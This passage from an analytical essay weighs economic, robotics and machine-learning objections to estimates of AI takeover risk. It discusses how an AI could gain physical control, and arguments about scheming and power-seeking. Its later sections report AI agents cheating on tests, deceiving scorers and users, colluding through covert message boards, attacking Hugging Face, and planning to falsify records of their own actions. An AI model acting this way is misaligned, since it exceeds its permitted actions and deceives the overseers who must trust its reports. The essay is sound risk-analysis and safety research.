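The effect on gradual loss of influence could go either way, as the earlier totals of 10.7% and 17.1% showed. Peaceful trade doesn't guarantee people a large share of resources. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both can gain by making peace and dividing the 20% they save. If the AI systems instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, they would expect 93.1% from fighting and people would expect 4.9%. Both sides would still gain from peace, but people would get only between 4.9% and 6.9%.

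A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI rights for human safety* accepts that AI systems might come to own almost all property. The commenter compares humanity with South Korea, which grew rich by trading with the much richer United States, and thinks a small share of an enormous total could be very comfortable. That could be true, but South Korea also governs itself, and people who owned a twentieth of the world might have little say over the rest. If that became permanent, it would be an AI catastrophe even though the AI systems had never stolen anything.

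Trade may also only delay a takeover. Salib and Goldstein consider a system that stays peaceful while it is moderately powerful, uses its earnings to become much stronger, and then attacks. To prevent this, they would make its rights conditional on not increasing its power to harm people, and deny it any right to improve itself, copy itself or keep its affairs private. If the reader's estimate covers only the years to 2070, trade that keeps the peace until 2080 removes this danger from the estimate. If the estimate has no end date, the delay lowers it only to the extent that people use the time to make themselves safer.

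### Weak links

The growth objection starts from the observation that production needs many different tasks, and that a shortage in one limits the value of plenty in the others. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that each of us can use 100 million times more transistors on a desktop computer than people could in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive.

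Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a model of growth. Leaving aside an overall productivity term and the different importance of different tasks, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = [Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If σ were ½, for example, and machines supplied unlimited amounts of the tasks that now make up a share *s* of the value of output, total output would rise only to 1/(1 − *s*) times its present level.

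| Share of value from tasks with unlimited output | Total output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times the present level |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | Unlimited |

Most of the gain comes at the very end, when machines take over the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American data and found that machines had improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. The main benefit of automation was therefore moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks had been automated each year, an approach they call heroic, and they describe the paper as preliminary.

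Their projections depend heavily on which part of the past they use. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Income becomes infinite because nothing in the model limits growth once machines do everything, so the result shouldn't be taken literally.

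### The case for explosive growth

The case for explosive growth depends on a feedback loop. The human population can't double in a year, but if machines do the work, they can build more machines, which build still more. If machines also do the research, better technology makes them more productive researchers. Jones and Tonetti cite several papers on how this could produce explosive growth, including work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and by Tom Davidson. Jones and Tonetti don't dispute the mechanism, which is part of their own model, but they doubt that the last weak links will disappear quickly.

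*The case for AI property rights* describes an explosion in AI progress limited to software, based on a model by Davidson and Daniel Eth. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling their efficiency doubles the pace of research. If *r* is 2, each doubling of cumulative effort takes half as long as the one before, and progress explodes. If *r* is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long, and progress slows. The essay's author thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But past progress also drew on growing supplies of chips and data, so the author gives a software explosion only a 5–10% chance.

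Published growth estimates vary widely. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculate 0.7 points. Over ten years these add about 1% and 7% to output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, says that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger expects automation to come earlier and growth to reach at least 30% by then as a result. An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, one growing at 13% in less than six, and one at 30% in less than three. These figures come from particular models and people,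 so they don't show what a typical economist or AI researcher believes.

### How far the growth objection should move the estimate

Jones asks how the economy would grow if machines could perform every task a human can, so his answer that growth would be slow is not a reason to doubt that such machines will exist. Weak links in research could delay them, but halving the probability of very capable AI because of his growth forecast would go well beyond his argument.

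The objection fits better under physical means. An AI system could become strong enough to defeat humanity by outgrowing the rest of the world economy, but weak links, possibly including robots, make that harder. Suppose that 10 of the reader's 30 percentage points for physical means depended on outgrowing everyone else, and that the economist rules this out completely. The step falls to 20% and the total to 15.7%. The other 20 points cover systems that would win in other ways, such as through cyberattacks, weapons or control that people handed over, which don't require rapid economic growth.

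Jones and Tonetti mostly give reasons to expect explosive growth later, so ruling it out completely probably goes too far. If it arrives around 2060, an estimate through 2050 should drop by nearly all of the 10 points, but one through 2100 may drop by only a few. Their slower projection is a better reason for a lasting reduction, though it ends in 2075 with growth still rising.

Weak links could also make misuse more dangerous. Jones warns that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. He gives the example of someone using a powerful AI system to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The formula has the same asymmetry when σ = ½. Unlimited output of a task worth 2% of the economy adds only 2% to total output, but cutting that task to a hundredth of its normal level removes about two-thirds of total output. An economic collapse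 isn't extinction, so this justifies only a modest increase in the risk estimate. Raising the figure for misuse and seizures of power from 5% to 7% brings the total risk back up from 15.7% to 17.0%.

Weak links at first protect people from a gradual loss of influence. Suppose machines do tasks worth half of all output, people do the rest, and the machines become ten times as productive. With σ = ½, total output rises by 82%, and the share of income going to the human tasks rises from 50% to 91% because those tasks are now scarce. People are hard to push aside while everybody needs their work. But scarcity also makes their tasks the most profitable to automate, and if machines eventually take over the last of them, people lose the bargaining power those tasks gave them. A reader who expects this to happen eventually should therefore assign a later date to the gradual route, and lower its probability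 only if people are likely to use the extra decades to secure their influence in some other way.

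## Roboticists on whether an AI could act in the physical world

Many of the weak links that economists expect to hold back growth are manual tasks, which roboticists have been trying to automate for more than 65 years. Roboticists object that dexterity, touch, reliability and manufacturing improve far more slowly than language and reasoning. An AI system could therefore think better than any human and still be unable to keep a power station running or overpower anyone. In the invented example, this objection counts against the step in which the system gains the physical means to take over.

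### The dexterity objection

Rodney Brooks ran a robotics group at MIT and founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she took four times as long, although she could see the matches and still had feeling in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, and Brooks says nobody has built a robot hand with the sense of touch that such tasks need, even in a laboratory.

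Tesla and Figure hope to train humanoid robots on videos of people doing manual work. Brooks thinks the videos leave out what matters most, the sense of touch. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because people already knew how to record and transmit them in a form that kept what a listener, viewer or reader needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch. Most robots also still have a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

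Language models are a possible counterexample to this argument. Brooks admits that they surprised most researchers, himself included, by becoming fluent without any experience of the world beyond text. Enough video might similarly make up for the lack of touch. But a commenter on the essay points out that the text was already on the internet, whereas somebody would have to collect most of the data on manual work.

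Brooks has a business interest in the dispute because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, but some of those makers agree with him. In a January 2026 review of the field, he quotes a Wall Street Journal report of an industry event where one founder after another played down expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

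The objection is mostly about timing. In the same review, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. If they arrive in 2040 and an estimate of catastrophe runs to 2070, an AI system would have 30 years to use them. Brooks has scored his own dated predictions every year since 2018, so outsiders can check his record. But in many of them he predicts only that something won't happen before a certain year, so they count as correct however late it happens.

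Brooks's dates also don't assume the very capable AI in the example's first step. He doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, so part of his doubt about robots is doubt about AI, which the first step already covers. The probability of physical means should instead reflect how soon good robots would arrive if AI systems could already outdo the best engineers.

### How well robots worked in 2026

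Robot success rates are hard to compare because laboratories use different hardware, surroundings and test procedures, as *X2Real* (2026) notes. Results from a single test can still show what makes robots fail.

In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five programs trained specifically to control robots. The programs worked in simulated rooms on tasks such as picking an object out of clutter, and none succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. Success fell by over half when five or more other objects stood near the target, mainly because the robot went for the wrong one. No program ever retrieved an object from inside a container such as a drawer.

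The robots failed largely because they misjudged what was in front of them, so a more intelligent controller might do better. Their bodies were not the main problem, since Guru and colleagues kept only scenes in which a planning program, using information the robots lacked, had already completed the task.

In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple gave general-purpose AI models direct control of robot arms, without training them on the tasks. On real arms, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across twelve tasks, such as nesting cups and sorting tools into a bin. Two leading specialist programs succeeded in 49 and 30. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because it could recover when an error stopped the arm, while such an error ended the trial for the other two. On a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, the success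 rate rose from 35% with the older Opus 4.5 to 83% with Opus 5.5. This is evidence against the claim that manual skill must lag far behind reasoning, since a better general model also handled objects better.

It hardly affects the argument about hands. The real arms had two-fingered grippers, and Bagherieh and colleagues chose tasks those grippers could do. On the simulated benchmark, the best model failed in 173 of 1,200 attempts, and in 77 of those an ordinary grip didn't work because of the object's shape or weight. The real robot was also slow, taking 280 seconds on average to complete a task and spending three-quarters of that time waiting for the model to reason. Bagherieh and colleagues say the method is not yet practical.

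Even a high success rate can be too low for unsupervised work. In the real trials, 104 of 108 attempts succeeded. At that rate, a job of 20 such tasks would go entirely right only 47% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and nobody corrects them.

Humanoid robots have done some factory work. According to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts during an 11-month trial at a BMW plant. They ran for 1,250 robot-hours, averaging about one part every 50 seconds and less than four hours a day.

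### How many robots there are

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly output was growing.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
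| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid production is still growing fast. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Up 300%*, put shipments at up to 30,000 by August 2026. Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000. But Denain and Rivière say most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because most of the robots can't do much useful work.

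Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand was almost unlimited. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. New factories take at least six months to build, even in China. The world also makes only enough of certain precision gears, which let small motors move heavy limbs, for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Billions of people do physical work, and at 10 million a year it would take a century to make one billion robots.

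### What a takeover needs

An AI system trying to take over needs a way to get physical work done. It could build robots, take control of existing machines, or pay or order people to do the work.

The dexterity objection is strongest against a system that relies on its own robots, but even then some of it doesn't apply. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, because it could badly injure them if it fell. He expects this danger to keep humanoids out of workplaces shared with people, but it wouldn't deter a system that was willing to injure them. The robots also wouldn't need humanlike hands for every job. Delivery companies already use soft packages that suction cups can lift easily, and an AI system could redesign other work to suit simple machines. It would still have to build those machines in large numbers and keep them working.

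Software already runs much of the world's transport, industry and weaponry, and these machines can be powerful without hands. A roboticist's doubts about robot fingers are no reason to think this software is secure, and computer-security specialists know more about that. But people fuel, repair and supply the machines, so an AI that controlled them would still depend on human workers.

The objection has almost no force if people do the work. Brooks reports that the driverless-taxi company Waymo already pays people around $20 through an app for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. An AI system with money could hire people for much bigger jobs. One that controlled a government could order people to work, though whether they would obey is a question outside robotics.

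A system that depends on human workers can't kill everybody without destroying itself, because the power stations would soon stop. To survive without people, it would first have to replace their labour with machines, and the dexterity objection applies again to that step. Robots that could do 95% of the necessary jobs wouldn't be enough if the other 5% included repairing the robots. A system that didn't care about its own survival wouldn't have this problem, and neither would a person who used AI to cause a massacre.

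Dependence on workers also makes it harder for an AI system to keep control permanently. The people who run its power stations can go on strike or sabotage the stations, so it might rule for years and then lose control. It would have to keep these workers obedient until robots could replace them, or indefinitely if robots never could.

### Robots that build robots

Very capable AI might speed up robotics. Damon Binder argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. If robots can then build more robots and the factories that make them, industry could grow without needing more human workers.

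Researchers at Forethought have studied this possibility since 2025 under the name "industrial explosion". Their podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases. First AI systems direct human workers, then robots build more robots without human labour, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. In the episode, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would impose.

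Binder estimates slower growth. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. According to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), he finds that it could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

The difference between these rates would greatly affect how soon a system could do without people. If the world had 100,000 useful robots and their number doubled every year, it would reach a billion in about 13 years, compared with about three months if it doubled every week. At the slower rate, the system might need human workers for another decade after useful robots appeared.

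Some critics think the estimates are too cautious. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one commenter objected to treating the fastest reproduction in nature as an upper limit, and compared this to assuming no robot could outrun a cheetah. The discussion also reports David Manheim's concern about the phase in which AI systems direct human workers. If the best workers are many times better than average, good direction could raise output by more than Forethought assumed.

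Others are less convinced that an industrial explosion will happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that it is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. Binder's estimate of annual doubling can't refute Brooks, because it assumes free labour, which requires robots that can already do the work. Binder's claim that an AI system could operate a robot is a better answer, and the Apple trials support it for simple grippers. But developing better hands requires building them, wearing them out and trying again, which takes time however clever the designer is.

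In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks argues that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and that technologies take decades to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these periods, Brooks replied that people in all his examples had made the same mistake of thinking "this time is different". His history is good evidence about human institutions, but some of the delays came from customers who didn't want to change how they worked. An AI system that ran its own factories wouldn't have to persuade customers, though it would still have to test its hardware.

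### How far the objection should move the estimate

In the invented example, a roboticist lowered the probability of sufficient physical means from 30% to 10%, and the total fell from 18.5% to 12.9%. This is reasonable if the system would usually have to build its own robots. Suppose 25 of the 30 percentage points depend on such robots, and the roboticist persuades the reader to remove 20 of those points. The other five, which depend on existing machines and human workers, don't change, so 10 points remain.

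The estimate should fall further if it is for extinction within 15 years. Nearly all 30 points then depend on robots, because the system has little time to replace human labour. The reader might remove nine-tenths of them. If the outcome is a permanent loss of control at any date, the system can use people until better robots are available. Perhaps only ten points then depend on an early supply of robots, and the reader removes half of those.

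| Outcome | Points that depend on robots | Physical means after the objection | Total after the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25 | 10% | 12.9% |
| Extinction within 15 years | 30 | 3% | 10.9% |
| Permanent loss of control at any date | 10 | 25% | 17.1% |

Every row starts from 18.5% so that the falls can be compared, but an estimate of extinction within 15 years should start lower, partly because a gradual loss of influence is unlikely to kill everyone that quickly. Without that route, the total starts at 13.1%, and the objection cuts it to 4.9%.

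The objection barely changes the probability of misuse, because people who misuse AI can do the physical work themselves. It may lower the probability that people ever gradually lose influence, but only if they use the delay to secure their position or robots never become good enough to replace them. The same was true of the economists' weak links. If the reader lowers the probability of that route from 8% to 6% and also accepts the roboticist's original 10% for physical means, the total falls to 11.4%.

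New results could change these figures quickly. If general-purpose AI models keep improving with simple grippers but make little progress with jointed hands, that would support Brooks's view that the hands and their sense of touch are the main obstacle. If the models also learn to use jointed hands well, and manufacturers can make such hands durable and cheap, that would justify restoring most of the 20 points the roboticist took off.

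## Machine-learning researchers on whether AI systems will pursue goals

A roboticist's doubts about robot hands matter less if an AI system would never try to take control. In the invented example, the reader gives a 50% chance that a very capable system pursues goals that conflict with people's. Some machine-learning researchers think that is far too high. The dispute is hard to follow because people use "goal-directed" for three different claims.

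The weakest claim is that AI systems pursue an objective through long tasks, planning and trying again when something fails. A stronger claim is that they have stable aims of their own, which nobody assigned and which stay the same across tasks. The strongest is that those aims lead them to seek enough power to disempower humanity. An accountant who works for a month on a client's tax return shows only persistence. An accountant who diverts money from every client to the same cause has a stable aim of her own, but she seeks power only if the cause requires it.

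Persistence is part of Carlsmith's first premise, which requires systems that make and carry out plans. In the invented example, the 50% estimate covers both persistence and stable aims that conflict with ours. Power-seeking falls mostly under the next step, the 80% chance that seizing control would serve those aims better than trade.

### Counting arguments

One reason to expect bad aims is that there are so many of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, describes the general form of this argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Carlsmith applied this kind of argument to scheming, which means behaving well during training to pursue some other aim later. Almost any long-term aim could give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that honestly does what its trainers reward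 needs a fairly specific aim. Other things being equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) by constructing a parallel argument with a false conclusion. Suppose researchers train a neural network to add four-digit numbers by showing it 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, so a network that gets all 992 right could answer the other 99,999,008 in any way, and nearly all of those ways are wrong. Someone using a counting argument would predict that the network memorises its examples and fails on everything else, but such networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

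Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these were close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Training evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the examples, so we can't infer how likely a bad result is from the number of bad possibilities.

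Readers of the essay replied that a counting argument should give simple aims more weight, because training seems to favour simple solutions. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe an aim halves its weight, and the intended aim takes 20 bits. If about a million rival aims (2²⁰) take 45 bits each, their combined weight is 1/32 of the intended aim's, and training produces one of them 3% of the time. If the same number of rivals take 35 bits each, their combined weight is 32 times the intended aim's, and training produces one of them 97% of the time. The corrected argument is valid, but nobody has the figures it needs.

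Another reply, which seems stronger, is that success on ordinary tests can't count against scheming as it counts against memorisation. We know that networks learn to add, rather than memorise answers, because we can test them on new problems. But a schemer would also do well on new problems, because answering correctly lets it avoid correction. This reply assumes a system that understands its situation and plans ahead, which the small networks in the parallel argument certainly don't.

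Belrose and Pope also gave positive reasons to doubt scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, but a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when a subtle cue shows that it could escape. They concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously was perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting can't by itself justify a figure nearly that low, so their estimate must rest mostly on these other reasons, which they set out only briefly.

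### Reward and inner aims

In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Alexander Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without becoming its goal, so it doesn't follow that the system will want reward and might seize control of whatever provides it. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for practising the piano may come to love music rather than praise.

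She may also come to love praise. Turner's point removes a reason to expect one particular bad aim, but it doesn't show which aim the system will have. He later limited the essay's claim to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without first building a model of the world.

Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that AI systems will have definite inner aims at all. They think a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that people describe the pattern as a goal. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes surgical plans and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Someone might say this planner aims to avoid lawsuits, but if it considered vastly more plans, they would expect it to find odd ones that fool the second program, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than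 to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Their argument is a fair warning against reading human ambition into software, though the planner is much simpler than an agent that reasons about its own plans.

Experiments show that an AI system can learn the wrong goal and that a small change to its training can sometimes correct it. A reader of the essay describes a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games solved the problem. This worked because the error was visible, and it would not correct a system that had learned what its trainers wanted but collected the coin only while they were watching.

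### Grace's gaps in the basic case

In her AI Impacts essay on counterarguments, Katja Grace asked how goal-directed an AI system must be for the case for catastrophe to hold. A perfect maximiser, which always does whatever best serves a single measure of success, has a reason to control anything that could affect that measure. But no physical system can do all the calculation this requires. Grace calls systems that only push towards a goal pseudo-agents, and they range from a thermostat to a system that buys up mines to keep a room at 68 degrees.

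She puts weak pseudo-agents near the thermostat end of the range. They reliably bring about some result without searching for new ways to do it. A household robot built entirely from rules such as "if in the hallway, move north" could tidy a house without ever planning to improve itself. Customers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

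Another argument is that systems will make themselves more like maximisers because inconsistent preferences leave them worse off. Grace doubts that this always works. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It might notice some inconsistency in how it treats oranges and pears and decide to value them equally, but its preferences would still be circular.

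She also questions whether slightly wrong values would be disastrous. People's values differ, and we don't usually regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe. If AI systems learn our values as well as they have learned what faces look like, their errors may be no larger than the differences between people. But she makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share our values, since its real values could be almost anything.

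Grace described what the world would look like if each gap mattered. In one of her scenarios, AI systems try to make Walmart profitable or direct traffic, and rarely do anything shocking. In another, most demand is for systems that turn one thing into another, such as text into pictures, rather than systems that try to bring about an outcome. We can compare these descriptions with what has happened since 2022.

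### What a power-seeking theorem proves

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines the best-known attempt, which Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They consider an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V(s) − R(s)].

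R(s) is the reward in state s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from that state on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. A state therefore has a lot of power if an agent in it could do well under many different reward functions.

Turner and colleagues proved that if the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" means that if we shuffle the same rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles give more power to the first state as to the second. Under some further conditions, they also proved that an action which keeps more options open tends to be the best one.

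Suppose an agent can either shut down or go through a door and stay forever in one of three rooms. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown is the best outcome in six of the 24 possible orders, so in the other 18 the agent gets the most reward by avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

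Thorstad objects that the proof covers all possible ways of assigning rewards, while developers choose particular ones. If they give shutdown a reward of 4, it doesn't matter that 18 other assignments would have made the agent avoid it. He draws an analogy with an agent who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral value of these actions would favour harming her, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. To apply the theorem to real systems, one would have to show that developers can easily end up with something like a random shuffle.

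He also changes the example so that the same reasoning gives a reassuring answer. He replaces the shutdown state with a large set of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If there are three rooms and ten Dreamland states, the best outcome is in Dreamland for 10/13, or 77%, of the possible assignments. Either agents would enter Dreamland, which would give us an easy way to make them harmless, or they would see that its states are all much the same, which would mean that counting states was a poor guide to their behaviour.

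An earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares has a similar weakness. It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent takes resources from the regions it cares about least. Thorstad points out that the designers set how much the agent cares about each region. If they gave the human region the most weight, the agent would send resources to us under the same mathematics.

Thorstad's other main objection, like Svarc's, is about degree. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The conclusions of later theorems, including one by Krakovna and Kramar on trained agents, are still only about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

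According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also found that if we assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, we can conclude only that the agent would favour keeping its options open, keeping its present goals and leaving less to chance. Disempowering humanity might even close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Thorstad is right that the theorem can't support a high probability of takeover, but it doesn't support a low one either. Developers don't choose a system's aims directly, and the coin experiment shows that a sensible reward can still produce the wrong aim.

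### Undercutting the premise without refuting it

Most of these objections undercut an argument that AI systems will have conflicting goals, but few rebut the conclusion itself. Thorstad's and Turner's objections only undercut, and the parallel with addition does the same unless it also shows that training favours the aims people intend. The rebuttals are the claim that networks are poorly suited to scheming, Grace's suggestion that AI systems will learn values as well as they learned faces, and her point about what customers want.

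Suppose the reader would have given conflicting goals a 30% chance without counting arguments or power-seeking theorems, and that those arguments raised it to 50%. If an objection completely undercuts them, the step returns to 30% and the total falls from 18.5% to 15.1%. To go from 30% to 10%, the reader also needs evidence about four times as likely if AI systems don't have conflicting goals as if they do.

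Thorstad's objection about degree may also show that the estimate is missing a step. If the reader's 80% means only that control would be useful to the system, the estimate should also include the probability that the system would take control despite everything else it cares about. Setting that probability at 60%, with the original 50% for conflicting goals, would also bring the total to 15.1%. If the 80% already accounts for everything the system cares about, adding the step would count the same doubt twice.

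### How agents behaved in long tasks

By 2026 researchers could test part of the premise by watching AI agents work for hours or days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its results in the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). According to an online summary of the report, agents cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks that required eight hours or more, for example by searching for hidden test cases. The summary also says that about 25 of 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour involved deception, and that in five of these the deception could have fooled users even on closer inspection. The deception figures don't show how often agents deceive people in ordinary use, because METR had already picked out the 44 incidents as misaligned.

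In July, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work separately, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI called highly persistent. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

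ExploitGym's developers estimate that nobody can solve 30–40% of its tasks in the permitted way. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and soon found one that would have worked. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got the answer, so they kept working on ways to deceive it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scorer worked than to find the answers to their tasks.

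The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents already using the message board before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data were interested in falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% tested this on a small scale. The purpose seems to have been to trick the scorer. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

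A LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, quotes the case of one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to join in.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say nothing important to their conclusions is missing without explanation. They weren't allowed to investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

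The behaviour seen in the attack doesn't appear to be limited to one company's agents. Wijk and colleagues say that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, and refer to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

### Two readings of the attack

Someone worried about takeover can say they predicted this. The agents acquired passwords, computers and allies because these helped them meet their objective, though nobody had told them to value any of those things. They knew where the limits were and crossed them. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. Barnett and colleagues said in 2025 that people had rarely if ever caught AI systems plotting, but that is no longer true if plotting against an automatic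 scorer counts.

A sceptic can answer that the agents were trying to pass the test they were given. They didn't use their access for projects of their own, and the activity declined sharply when many of their runs ended. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which may explain why they helped one another so readily. On this reading, the attack shows dangerous persistence on an assigned task, but not a stable aim that conflicts with ours.

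The attack doesn't settle the dispute over reward, either. The agents preferred to get a passing score without completing the task rather than fail honestly, which meets half of Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But they didn't have to choose between completing the task and getting the score, and some gave up their own chance of a score to help others. A score in a test also differs from a reward in training.

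On both readings, the agents could pursue an objective for days. A reader might give an attack like this a 20% chance if AI agents can do that and a 1% chance if they can't. The attack would then raise the reader's probability that they can from 50% to 95%. Among persistent agents, the reader might put the chance of such an attack at 24% if they have stable aims of their own and 16% if they pursue only their current task. The attack would then raise the probability of stable aims only from 50% to 60%.

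Testing the same model in very different situations would give better evidence of whether it has stable aims. If it tried to gain the same kind of access while writing a novel, planning a holiday and debugging a program, when none of these tasks required it, that would suggest an aim of its own. If it left such opportunities alone whenever its task was easy, that would support the sceptic. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If removing those runs stopped the misbehaviour, it would look more like a bad habit than a hidden aim.

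### How far the objection should move the estimate

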